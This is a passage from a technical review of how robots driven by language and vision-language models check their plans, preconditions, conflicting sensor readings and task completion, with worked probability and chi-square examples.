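| Qwen 14B | 70.7% | 55.4% | 42.4% |

Specific feedback worked much better but still left many errors, even though the feedback was always correct. A real checker will sometimes report that an object is absent when the camera has missed it.

The planner must also be able to report that a task is impossible. Otherwise, when the washing machine is removed from a plan, the planner may just substitute the shower. The checker should therefore test the revised subgoal too, including whether it still serves the original instruction.

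### A risk gate before planning

A check can also take place before there is a plan. Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, put a risk gate between the user's instruction and a navigation planner. A language model reads the instruction and a text summary of a stored map, then gives three scores from 0 to 1. The ambiguity score s_a is high for "go to the chair" when there are several chairs. The hallucination score s_h is high if the instruction names something that isn't on the map, such as a piano. The conflict score s_c is high if the parts of the instruction don't fit together, as with a refrigerator in the bedroom. The combined risk is

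R = 0.30 s_a + 0.40 s_h + 0.30 s_c

The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If s_h is above 0.80 or s_c is above 0.85, reject the instruction.
2. Otherwise, if s_a is above 0.40, ask the user to clarify.
3. Otherwise, go ahead if R is at most 0.30, ask if it is at most 0.70, and reject if it is higher.

The first rule is needed because a weighted average can hide a serious problem. If the target is almost certainly missing, with s_h at 0.90, and the other scores are zero, R is only 0.36. The third rule alone would then make the robot ask a question about the missing piano. The hard ceiling on s_h makes it reject the instruction instead.

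The ceilings still let some high scores through. An s_h of 0.75 with the other scores at zero gives an R of 0.30, so the gate passes the instruction, although the planner can still decline it later. A conflict score of 0.85 on its own also passes, with an R of 0.255. The third rule never rejects an instruction at these settings, because the largest R that can get past the first two rules is 0.695.

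If the 0.90 were a calibrated probability that the target was missing, the chance that all the preconditions held would be at most 0.10, whatever the other scores were. But the three scores are a language model's ratings, and the researchers chose the weights on a small validation set. The cost-based threshold can't be applied to R until someone measures how often instructions with a given score are sound.

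### What the gate gains and costs

Sobczak and colleagues tested the gate on TRUST-NAV, their set of 206 instructions for a robot in one simulated apartment. They compared it with a plain language-model planner, which had a list of objects but not their positions, and with a planner that could query the map through software tools. The gated system used the same tools, and all three systems used GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows the number of correct decisions to go ahead, ask or reject, calculated from the paper's percentages.

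| Instructions | Plain planner | Planner with tools | Planner with tools and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one target (34) | 33 | 34 | 31 |
| Valid, several targets (61) | 57 | 48 | 44 |
| Ambiguous (41) | 32 | 24 | 36 |
| Missing object (40) | 27 | 37 | 33 |
| Conflicting (30) | 26 | 26 | 29 |
| All (206) | 175 | 169 | 173 |

The gate was best on ambiguous and conflicting instructions, but the planner with tools did better at rejecting missing objects. Looking up a name in the map is a simple search, and a tool can do it more reliably than a language model can by rating a summary. Across all 206 instructions, the plain planner was slightly ahead.

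On the 95 valid instructions, the gated system stopped needlessly 20 times, compared with 13 for the planner with tools and 5 for the plain planner. It produced 57 correct plans, compared with 74 and 82 for the other two. The gate's caution, which the paper gives as the reason, is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gated system also made more errors when it went ahead with instructions that had several targets. It went ahead with 44 of these and got 26 plans right, while the planner with tools but no gate went ahead with 48 and got 40 right.

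Whether the gate is worth using depends on how often users give faulty instructions. In TRUST-NAV, more than half of the instructions are faulty. Compared with the plain planner, the gate made 13 more correct decisions on faulty instructions and 15 more needless stops on valid ones. If only one instruction in twenty were faulty, the same rates would mean about 26 extra needless stops for each additional faulty instruction handled correctly. The gate would then be worth using only if mishandling a faulty instruction were at least 26 times as bad as stopping needlessly. Some of those mistakes are mild, since rejecting an ambiguous instruction instead of asking about it counts as wrong.

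The gate compares words with a stored map and uses no live sensor readings. If someone moved a chair after the robot made its map, the gate would approve a trip to the old spot. It would also reject a request involving a piano added since then. TRUST-NAV includes neither perception errors nor changes in the scene, so its results don't show how the gate would handle them. Because the gate examines the instruction before planning starts, it can't catch an impossible step that the planner adds.

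### Reviewing a plan as text

*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) checks the finished plan without any information about the scene. One language model call translates the task into a logical formula. Another reviews the plan using a short window of neighbouring actions, and can keep, move or remove an action or add a missing one. In a plan for making tea, this review can catch a repeated "pour tea" and a missing step for adding a tea bag. It can't detect a lack of tea bags or an upside-down cup.

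Grigorev and colleagues tested it on household plans written by a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, with Claude as the checker. They counted differences from a reference plan for each task.

| Errors per plan | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | 16.48 | 9.47 |
| Missing actions | 10.28 | 10.17 |
| Extra actions | 9.14 | 8.32 |

The review changed the order substantially but recovered almost none of the missing actions. When Llama 3.2 1B did the checking itself, the number of missing actions rose to 11.18. Removing the logical formula made little difference, and order errors rose only to 9.80. This may be partly because the formula in the paper's tea example requires each step to happen at some point but doesn't fix the order.

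The order score is also a rough measure. It compares the two plans position by position, so one extra action near the start can make all the later ones count as wrong. A shorter plan can score better just because it has fewer positions to compare. The drop from 16.48 to 9.47 doesn't show that a robot would complete more tasks.

### Adding objects and images to the review

The checker can catch more errors if it receives some information about the scene. In *RePlan-Bot* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a language model reviews the subgoals using the instruction and a list of detected objects. If the plan is to pick up a sponge that is probably in a closed cabinet, the reviewer adds a step to open the cabinet. If the robot takes too long to find a cup and has detected a mug, the reviewer may change the target to the mug. This helps if the user doesn't mind which one the robot brings, but the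 same kind of substitution also replaced a washing machine with a shower. The reviewer also depends on the detector because it receives object names rather than the image.

A VLM can compare the plan with the image directly. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a reviewer to check the plan against the initial observation before another model writes the robot's code. The reviewer checks for misperceived objects, missing preconditions, steps in the wrong order and actions on the wrong objects. If it finds a problem, the planner revises the plan and the reviewer checks it again, until the plan passes or reaches the revision limit.

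The team of models that includes this reviewer solved 36.3% of the tasks in a simulated benchmark, compared with 23.2% for a single coding model. Neither system had learned extra skills beforehand. The team could also retry after a failure and check individual steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the plan review.

Ahmad and colleagues provide a more direct measure. Their robot runs a behaviour tree, a branching program that tests conditions and starts skills based on the results. Before the robot moves, GPT-4o receives the tree, the skills and their conditions, two camera views, and a scene graph, which is a map of the objects and their relationships. The model then predicts whether the plan will fail, identifies the skill and condition responsible, and suggests a correction.

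On 16 recorded failures from a real robot arm, checking only before the start led to success in 5 cases (31.25%). Some failures arose after that check. In one, a person put a red object in the gripper after the plan had passed, so the robot could no longer grasp the blue object it needed.

### Checking again before each step

Ahmad and colleagues therefore had the VLM recheck the preconditions before each skill, using new images and an updated scene graph. If a condition no longer holds, the software marks it as unmet and the planner adds steps to restore it. In the example with the red object, the robot first puts that object down. This version handled all 16 failures, with ten repetitions of each, although it also checked whether each skill had been completed. Adding the review of the whole plan didn't raise the success rate, but it avoided some VLM queries and wasted movements.

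Success depended more on the scene graph than on the images. It fell from 100% with two images to 98% with one and 95% with none, while removing the scene graph lowered it to 91.25%. A checker without images would repeat any error in the graph, which the researchers note isn't always accurate. The checker raised no false alarms in 30 runs without a failure, ten for each of the three tasks. Even if those runs were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one run in ten.

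The table shows what each kind of check can detect if it works as intended.

| Contradiction | Plan as text | Instruction against stored map | Plan against first image | Subgoal against current image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot serves the tea before adding a tea bag | Yes | No | Yes | Only when it reaches the faulty step |
| Object named by the user isn't there | No | Yes, if the map is up to date | Only if its place is in view | Only if its place is in view |
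| Jar visibly blocks the shelf from the start | No | Only if the map includes it | Yes | Yes |
| Someone puts a jar on the shelf after the start | No | No | No | Yes, if the jar is in view |
| Bag hides a jar on the shelf | No | Only if the map includes it | No | Only with another view or sensor |

Checking before each step can require many model queries. Yu and colleagues reduce the number by storing scene graphs from earlier attempts at the same subgoal, such as picking up a pot. If the current graph is similar enough to a stored one, the robot acts without querying a language model. If not, the model assesses whether the difference matters, then approves the scene or writes a repair. In a household simulator, they report success rates up to 25–30% higher than those of VLM-based methods, with tasks finished 20–30% faster on average.

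The shortcut has two weaknesses. A jar on an otherwise familiar shelf may change the similarity score only slightly, even if the jar is the one difference that matters. The published procedure also adds a scene to the store as soon as the language model approves it, before the robot has tried the action. If the model wrongly approves the blocked shelf, the next similar scene can match that stored mistake, and the robot then skips the language model check.

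## Comparing sensors that disagree

Suppose a robot is about to put a mug on a shelf. The camera image appears to show the mug in the gripper, but the fingers have closed almost completely, as they would if the gripper were empty. A checker that receives both readings has to determine how much weight to give each one and whether the disagreement alone is reason to stop.

### Three kinds of comparison

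The checker may compare a claim from the planner, such as "The mug is in the gripper", with a new image. The claim has no error rate attached and often comes from an earlier image of the same scene. If the new image contradicts it, the claim is probably out of date or was wrong from the start. Agreement supports the claim only if the new image was clear enough to have shown an empty gripper.

Engineers can find out in advance how often each sensor errs. When two sensors disagree about the same thing at the same moment, at least one is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which, so the robot needs a third source or another reading.

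The checker can also compare a reading with what earlier readings predict. If the robot has recorded where it put the mug down and how far it has driven since, the software can calculate where the mug should appear. A mismatch could come from a bad reading or from someone moving the mug. This comparison can't reveal a constant error, though. If a crooked camera places everything 0.15 m too far left, its readings will still match predictions based on its own earlier images, and only a second sensor can reveal the error.

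### Combining readings by likelihood ratio

For a fact that is true or false, the standard way to combine sensors is to multiply odds:

new odds = old odds × P(reading | fact true) / P(reading | fact false)

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much better the reading fits one possibility than the other. Engineers can estimate it by closing the gripper many times, both with and without a mug. Suppose a finger width like the current one occurs in 3% of the trials with a mug and 60% of the trials without. The reading is then 20 times as likely if the gripper is empty as it is if the gripper holds a mug.

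The camera gives a probability of 0.90 that the gripper holds the mug, or odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying by the finger width's likelihood ratio of 1/20 gives odds of 0.45 to 1, which is a probability of 0.45 / 1.45, or 0.31. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 occasions when a calibrated camera model reports 0.90, the gripper holds the mug in 900, and 27 of those produce this finger width. The gripper is empty in the other 100, and 60 of those produce it. The gripper holds the mug in 27 of these 87 cases, or 31%.

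The result depends heavily on the camera model's calibration. If answers given with 0.90 confidence are right only 75% of the time, the combined probability should be 0.13. If the model's confidence had been 0.99, the result would be 0.83, and the robot might go ahead with an empty gripper even though its touch sensor is good.

The calculation also has to count prior knowledge only once. Suppose the robot's grasps succeed 80% of the time, so the odds of success are 4 to 1 before it takes any reading. A camera model and a touch model each include these prior odds, and each gives a 0.90 probability of success, or 9 to 1. Multiplying their odds gives 81 to 1, or 0.988, but this counts the prior odds twice. Dividing by 4 corrects this and gives about 20 to 1, or 0.953.

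This is the same arithmetic that RoVLaP uses to combine successive looks, and it likewise requires the sensors' errors to be independent given the true state. Touch and vision are a good pair because glare on the mug does not affect the width between the fingers.

### The chi-square gate

Positions and distances need a different test, because two good sensors almost never give exactly the same number. The question is whether the gap is larger than their ordinary noise can explain. If sensors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ report x₁ and x₂, and their errors are independent, the checker computes

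d² = (x₁ − x₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

When both sensors are working and their errors follow a normal distribution, d² has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. It exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so engineers often use 3.84 as the limit.

Suppose a camera's estimate of the mug's position has a standard deviation of 0.04 m and a depth sensor's has 0.03 m. The standard deviation of their difference is √(0.04² + 0.03²), or 0.05 m. If the two positions are 0.15 m apart, d² is 0.0225 / 0.0025, or 9, and the gate flags a conflict. In dim light the camera is less precise, and the standard deviation of the difference rises to 0.10 m. The same 0.15 m gap now gives a d² of 2.25 and passes.

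| | Standard deviation 0.05 m | Standard deviation 0.10 m |
|---|---|---|
| d² for a gap of 0.15 m | 9 | 2.25 |
| Result at a limit of 3.84 | Conflict | Pass |
| Smallest gap that triggers the gate | 0.098 m | 0.196 m |
| False alarms when the sensors are sound | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of catching a constant error of 0.15 m | 85% | 32% |

The false alarm rate stays at 5% in both columns, so tracking false alarms would not reveal that the gate had started missing most real conflicts. When sensors are noisy, a pass is weak evidence that they agree. If an error of 0.15 m would make the robot miss the mug, a checker with a standard deviation of 0.10 m should report an inconclusive result.

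If the true standard deviation of the noise is 0.10 m but the software assumes 0.05 m, the gate raises a false alarm in about a third of comparisons. Raising the assumed noise reduces these alarms, but raising it too far hides real conflicts. Even when the assumed noise is correct, a task with 20 independent comparisons has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at a limit of 3.84. Raising the limit to 6.63, which each comparison exceeds by chance only 1% of the time, lowers this to 18%, and the d² of 9 would still trigger the gate.

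For several measurements at once, such as the three coordinates of the mug, the formula becomes

d² = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

where r lists the differences and S is their covariance matrix, which holds the noise of each difference and how they vary together. The 5% limit rises to 5.99 for two coordinates and 7.81 for three. Pooling the coordinates can dilute an error in one of them. With a standard deviation of 0.05 m, a gap of 0.11 m in height alone gives 4.84, which fails the one-coordinate test but passes the three-coordinate test if the other two agree.

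The gate can also compare a sensor reading with a prediction. The predicted position replaces x₂, and its variance replaces σ₂². That variance grows as the robot drives or as time passes since the last reading, so a check against an old prediction can detect only large errors.

### Why an average can hide a conflict

Fusion produces the best single estimate, assuming every sensor is working. Conflict detection tests that assumption, which usually can't be done from the fused estimate alone.

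Suppose the camera puts the mug at 0.60 m and the depth sensor puts it at 0.75 m, with the original standard deviations of 0.04 m and 0.03 m. The usual weighted average, which gives each reading a weight of 1/σ², is 0.696 m with a standard deviation of 0.024 m, so it looks more precise than either reading. The standard deviation would be the same if both sensors had reported 0.696 m, because the formula doesn't use the gap between the readings. If one sensor has failed, the mug is probably near 0.60 m or near 0.75 m, but the arm will reach for a point between them.

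Combining probabilities can also hide disagreement. If the odds start even and one sensor favours "holding" by 19 to 1 while another favours "empty" by 19 to 1, the combined probability of "holding" is 0.50. Two sensors that detected nothing useful would give the same result. The robot may have a broken sensor in the first case, whereas it needs a better view in the second.

A likelihood ratio can miss a reading that fits neither possibility. Suppose the fingers stop at a width that occurs in 1% of trials with a mug and 1% of trials with nothing. The ratio is 1, so the camera's estimate of 0.90 doesn't change. But the reading is rare in both cases, so the gripper may be holding something else, such as a tea towel.

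The checker should therefore keep the separate readings and test them before combining them. For yes-no facts, engineers can compare how often sensors disagree with how often they should. With the figures above, the fingers should be nearly closed in 8.7% of cases where the camera model reports 0.90. If the robot's log shows 30%, one of the error models is wrong, even if each disagreement looked like chance on its own.

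### Asking a VLM to settle it

With a robot built around a VLM, it is easier to put the image and a sentence describing the other evidence into one prompt and ask the model for a judgment. The model then combines them by rules that nobody specified. Several studies have tested what happens when the text and the image in a prompt support different answers, but they used question answering with no robot involved.

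Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten VLMs on photographs, documents, mathematics problems and web pages. They paired each of 5,500 questions with a passage that was correct, false or irrelevant, and warned the models that the text might contain errors. To measure reliance on text, they took the questions where a model's answer from the image alone differed from its answer from the text alone. The text preference ratio is the share of these questions on which the model kept its text answer when given both the image and the text, excluding cases where its new answer matched neither.

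The table shows results for questions about ordinary photographs.

| Model | Accuracy with no passage | Accuracy with a false passage | Text preference ratio with a false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

The paper calls this pattern "blind faith in text", although the phrase fits some models much better than others. The pattern also varied with the task, and GPT-4o's ratio was 18.0% on documents and 49.0% on mathematics. These are older models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

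Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text helped little, lowering its average ratio only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Placing the text before the image made another model, Phi3.5, rely more on the text. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples worked much better than instructions, raising LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with false passages from 28.7% to 71.3%. But its accuracy with correct passages fell from 92.3% to 87.6%, so as the model became more robust to false text, it also made somewhat less use of correct text.

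Other studies found the opposite bias. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) showed models a picture of one object with a caption naming another, then asked them to identify the object in either the picture or the caption. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often named the pictured object when asked about the caption. In *Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025), the percentage of answers that followed the image minus the percentage that followed the text ranged from +56.8 to −74.4 points across models and tasks. When asked whether two points in a network were connected, models tended to follow the text for small networks and the image for large ones.

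### One formula for both biases

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation that could cover both results. It borrows from research on human perception, where experiments found that people give less weight to a sense when it becomes less reliable. Their cue-combination model is the likelihood-ratio rule with an adjustable weight for each modality:

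s_J = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

Here s_J is the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's answer when the VLM has both sources. A positive value favours the text. The prior π₀ is the log-odds when the VLM has only the question. The evidence from the text, e_T, is the change in log-odds when the VLM also gets the passage, and e_V is the change when it gets the image instead. If both weights, β_T and β_V, were 1, the formula would be the ordinary rule for combining independent evidence.

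The experiment used 2,765 questions about documents, photographs and street or indoor scenes. In one, the image shows a blue sky but the passage describes a grey one. Each question was tested in 36 combinations of six levels of image blur, from none to 32 pixels, and six levels of text corruption, with 0% to 100% of the passage's words replaced at random. As one source got worse, the answers of the four open-weight VLMs shifted gradually towards the other.

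Barua and colleagues tested the formula on new cases, because a gradual shift doesn't prove that it is right. For each model and dataset, they fitted the two weights on the 11 combinations in which at most one source was degraded. They then predicted the log-odds for other questions in the 25 combinations in which both were degraded. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each rule predicted.

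| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source | 0.609 | 0.452 | 0.472 | 0.592 |
| Add the evidence, both weights 1 | 0.717 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| Add the evidence, fitted weights | 0.852 | 0.800 | 0.692 | 0.860 |

The models evidently blended the sources instead of picking the more confident one. Adding a term that let the strength of one source change the effect of the other improved R² by at most 0.001. The weights also carried over to new kinds of damage, namely blacked-out pixels and passages rewritten to support their answers less and less. They predicted these results about as well as newly fitted weights did, with R² within 0.021. Three larger models, of 7 to 12 billion parameters, gave similar results.

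A model may follow text because the passage supplies stronger evidence or because the model gives text more weight, and the formula separates these two reasons. On undamaged inputs, the average evidence from text was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the evidence from images. This is unsurprising, since the passage states its answer outright and the model must infer the image's answer from pixels. But Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave images more weight than text on all three datasets, while Gemma3-4B's weights were nearly equal or modestly favoured text.

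Qwen3.5-4B shows how a model can favour images and still follow the text. On the street and indoor scenes, its average text evidence was 4.77 and its average image evidence was −1.65. The weights were 0.48 for text and 0.71 for images, and the prior was −0.10. The formula gives

0.48 × 4.77 − 0.71 × 1.65 − 0.10 ≈ 1.0

which is a probability of about 0.73 for the text's answer. On documents, the same model's image evidence was almost twice as strong, at −3.03, and the weighted contributions of text and image nearly cancelled out. A study that used only street scenes could have reported a text bias, and one that used only documents might have found none.

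This makes the conflicting reports compatible, but it doesn't prove that the formula explains each of them. In the network task, the text might have become weaker evidence as the network grew, or the weights might have changed. Barua and colleagues point out that measuring e_T and e_V at each level of difficulty would show which happened.

The weights are also fitted after the fact, so an engineer has to test each new model or task to obtain them. They describe a choice between two supplied answers. When the models reasoned before choosing, their choice matched the sign of s_J in 75% to 82% of the cases where swapping the answer labels made no difference. The fitted weights may also include an order effect, because the prompts always placed the image before the passage. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) warns that with a fixed layout, apparent reliance on text can partly reflect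 the position of the evidence.

*Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) adds a reason not to reuse weights from another task. The researchers degraded either the image or the text and kept the other clean. When the image was a picture of a written arithmetic problem, five of six models moved away from damaged text more strongly than from a damaged image. With charts and written reports, all six moved away from the damaged chart more strongly than from the damaged report. The reversal remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each kind of damage lowered accuracy, and after they replaced the charts with pictures of tables. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash also reacted more strongly to damaged charts than to damaged reports. An engineer therefore can't assume that a VLM will discount a blurred image by the right amount just because it does so for charts.

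### Does the model report the conflict?

A VLM that gave each source the ideal weight would still only be fusing the evidence. To check consistency, it must also report when the sources disagree, and the cue-combination experiments didn't test that.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested whether models report contradictions between paired sources. Half the pairs were mismatched, so a model that never reported a mismatch would score 50%. They either told the model to report contradictions or had it answer from each source separately and then compare the answers. These are GPT-4o's scores.

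| Task | Told to report a mismatch | Separate answers, then compared |
|---|---|---|
| Are two points in a network connected? | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Is a function convex? | 87.3% | 85.0% |
| Roots of a polynomial | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| Science questions | 78.3% | 79.3% |
| Spatial relations in photographs | 76.3% | 68.7% |

The last row is closest to a robot's scene facts because it includes relations such as "on top of", and separate answers did worse there. Comparing two answers helps only if both are reasonably accurate.

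The wording of a question may also hide a planner's mistake. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, asked questions such as "What color is the ball?" about pictures with no ball. GPT-4o accepted the false assumption in 57% to 59% of cases, depending on which model judged the answers. Asking GPT-4o to check first whether the image contained what the question mentioned barely changed this rate. The same request helped Qwen2-VL-7B, but it raised the 2-billion-parameter version's rate from about 41% to 60% according to one judge. False assumptions about relations between objects were harder to catch than assumptions about missing objects, which is a problem for robots because facts like "the mug is in the gripper" are relations.

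The model can fail even when it has the information it needs. Hua and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of their VLMs to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. On one set of photographs, classifiers using the final layers were nearly always right, even though the models' answers often followed the wrong source. A similar classifier might detect conflicts better than the model's written answer does, if the engineer has access to the activations and the result holds for images from a robot.

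### When the plan reaches the checker as text

Many checkers give a VLM the camera image and the proposed subgoal, often with a scene description. The experiments above suggest that the text could bias the check, but this is an inference because they tested question answering, not robots. A description such as "the top shelf is clear" is explicit, while the image may show only a dim shelf behind a bag. If a VLM combines the two as the cue-combination model predicts, the text will have the most influence when the image is poor, which is when the robot most needs an independent check. The planner's description would then help approve the planner's own subgoal.

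Chakraborty and colleagues found that VLMs named fewer absent objects when they had both an image and a text list. The image and list agreed, however, and a correct second source should help. Correct passages also raised accuracy for most models tested by Deng and colleagues, but the danger comes from text that is wrong and sounds certain.

The choice of VLM could reverse the verdict on the mug. Suppose the odds start even, the image favours "holding" by 9 to 1, and the model receives the finger reading as a sentence that favours "empty" by 20 to 1. The ordinary rule gives a probability of 0.31 that the gripper holds the mug. The weights that Barua and colleagues fitted on street and indoor scenes would give 0.53 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.23 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The study does not show that these weights apply to gripper readings, but the example shows why it is better to use a formula outside the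 model to combine readings from a sensor with a known error rate.

It is safer to leave the planner's claim out of the first question. The checker can give the VLM only the image and ask "What is on the top shelf?", and ordinary software can compare the answer with what the subgoal requires. The VLM loses any help a correct description would have provided, and the check still fails if the VLM misreads the image. Leading questions need the same care, since "Is the mug still in the gripper?" suggests that the mug was there.

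Engineers can measure the effect on their own robot by pairing images of known scenes with both true and false descriptions. If the image alone gives a 0.60 probability that the shelf is clear, and adding the planner's sentence raises it to 0.90, the sentence has multiplied the odds by six. If the shelf is actually blocked, that increase could make the robot accept it as clear instead of correctly requesting another look.

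## Checking progress during and after an action

A precondition check can show that the milk is in the gripper and the shelf is clear, but the carton can still slip on the way, or someone can move it. A success report from the skill is weak evidence that the action worked, because it may mean only that the arm finished its movement. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failures in VLAs, shows two models missing a grasp and continuing to the placing movement.

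Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners* that their robot arm completed 70–80% of its tabletop tasks when nobody interfered. When people moved objects or got in its way, it completed none if it followed its plan without feedback.

A completion check tests whether the robot has achieved the subgoal. For the milk, it could work like this:

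1. The gripper opens at the shelf, which triggers the check.
2. The robot takes a new image with a camera that can see the shelf.
3. The software asks a VLM, "Is the milk carton on the top shelf?"
4. If the answer is yes, the planner moves on to the next subgoal. If it is no, the robot tries again or makes a new plan. If the VLM can't tell, the robot looks from another angle or asks a person.

### A failure detector from 2024

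Zheng and colleagues built an early system of this kind, called KnowLoop. After every action, a VLM received an image from a fixed camera above the table and judged whether the action had worked. The researchers compared three prompts. With the first, the VLM judged whether the expected state held. With the second, it described how the objects were arranged before making the same judgment. With the third, it picked the next step of the plan, and the researchers counted a wrong pick as a report of failure.

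They also compared three confidence measures, namely the probability of the answer's token, the model's stated confidence, and entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible answers:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

With two answers, H is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when both are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give an H of 0.29, and probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 give 0.97.

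The test set had 72 successes and 70 failures from five tasks, such as putting a sponge in a drawer or closing the drawer. The researchers used LLaVA because GPT-4V's interface didn't provide token probabilities. The last three columns of the table show the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the researchers discarded more of the least certain ones.

| Prompt | Accuracy, all answers | Token probability | Entropy | Stated confidence |
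|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the expected state hold? | 57.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Describe the arrangement, then answer | 66.0% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Pick the next step | 29.2% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

LLaVA was a poor detector even with the better prompts, since guessing would be right about half the time on the yes-no questions. Token probability and entropy tie in the first two rows because they rank yes-no answers in the same order. Stated confidence was the least useful, and the model produced a usable score in only 46% to 69% of attempts, depending on the prompt.

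On the real robot, KnowLoop asked a person for the verdict whenever the entropy was above 0.6. The baselines always trusted the VLM.

| Task | GPT-4V alone | LLaVA alone | KnowLoop (LLaVA and human help) | Checks answered by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the sponge on the notebook | 10% | 30% | 70% | 28.0% |
| Put the phone in the drawer | 20% | 50% | 80% | 31.8% |
| Open the drawer | 40% | 10% | 70% | 21.8% |

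Some of this gain came from human help, and the study had no baseline in which a person answered the same number of randomly chosen checks. The entropy score probably contributed too, because LLaVA's accuracy in KnowLoop was 76% to 81% on the checks it answered itself, compared with 26% to 58% when it answered all of them. The success rates are consistent with as few as ten runs per task. False alarms also wasted a lot of work in this design, because the robot repeated the whole plan from the first step whenever a check returned "failed".

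### Waiting for a signal from the gripper

KnowLoop could run its check after each action because its skills had a clear end. A VLA produces a continuous stream of short movements, so the software must time its checks another way. Querying a VLM at regular intervals is simple, but each query adds another chance of a false success. If the VLM wrongly reports success in 5% of queries and the errors are independent, querying it every 10 seconds for two minutes gives a 46% chance of at least one false success.

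*Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (Choe, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) describes MPVI, a system in which a motion planner drives the robot between places and a VLA handles the objects. To detect when the VLA has finished, the software queries the VLM, but only when joint or gripper signals suggest that a pick or a place has just ended. The gripper is probably holding something if its fingers close and stop partway, and has probably released it if they open.

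One of their examples is a robot that has to pick up a trash can. A scheduled query sent the VLM all three camera views. The trash can was visible from the head camera, and the VLM reported success although the gripper hadn't closed. The gripper signal came 120 frames later, once the fingers had closed on something, and the software then sent only the view from that wrist. (The paper is inconsistent about this, since its appendix describes a check that uses the head camera.)

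Choe and colleagues tested the trigger on 12 simulated household tasks by replacing it with a query every 10 seconds. The average share of goal conditions met fell from 0.29 to 0.16, a drop of 47%. The VLA alone scored 0.14, so most of the system's advantage disappeared. On the task of picking up trash, the version with scheduled queries scored 0.37, compared with 0.63 for the VLA alone. Some premature "yes" answers sent the robot to its next location, and some wrong "no" answers kept the motion planner from taking over. If the scheduled queries always used all three views, as in the trash can example, part of the difference may come from the choice of camera.

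A gripper signal shows only that something happened. The fingers stop partway whether they close on the right object or the wrong one, so the VLM still has to identify it. If the arm freezes before it reaches anything, the gripper sends no signal and only a time limit ends the attempt.

### Asking about the result

MPVI queries the VLM about the state of the scene rather than the robot's action. A single image can show that "there is one soda can in the trash can," but confirming the event "the robot placed the soda can in the trash can" would take a series of images. MPVI also checks only the last state before the robot drives away. If the robot has to pick up a can and drop it in the trash, MPVI checks whether the can is in the trash, but not whether the robot is holding it beforehand. This reduces the number of queries, but a missed grasp may go unnoticed until time runs out.

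A question about the result can mislead if the answer was already "yes" before the action. If another carton of milk was on the top shelf from the start, the VLM could correctly report milk on the shelf even though the robot dropped the carton it was carrying. Comparing images from before and after the action, or asking about the number of cartons, would avoid this.

MPVI's prompt tells the VLM to answer only "yes" or "no", and to answer "yes" only if it is confident. If the robot's arm hides a carton, the VLM should therefore answer "no", and the VLA keeps working on a task it has already finished. When the time limit passes, the software marks the subgoal as failed and goes on to the next one.

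A separate "cannot tell" verdict would let the robot move its arm and look again. This verdict also matters when a robot learns from its attempts, since counting a doubtful attempt as a success could teach it a false rule. In *ProactiveVLA* (Tian, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a separate visual checker assesses each practice attempt. The system records successful, failed and uncertain attempts, and accepts a rule only if the recorded actions and the visual assessments support it.

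### Measuring where the object ended up

Software can answer some questions about an action's result by measuring distances instead of asking a VLM. Ren, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, a humanoid robot system called POT-VLA, in *Closing the Loop in Humanoid VLA*. A vision model outlines each relevant object in the camera image, and the depth readings inside the outline give the object's 3D position and size. Each object keeps one role throughout the subgoal, such as target, destination or support, and the software updates its record of the objects after every short series of movements.

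A geometric test specifies a relation, the objects involved, a limit, and how long the relation must hold. For a ball that belongs in a basket, the test could require the ball's centre to stay within 10 cm of the basket's centre for ten readings in a row. The time window keeps a ball that bounces out, or a single bad depth reading, from counting as success. It can also delay confirmation when the ball is in the basket. If each reading then has an independent 95% chance of passing, all ten pass about 60% of the time, so the software may need several tries to confirm the result.

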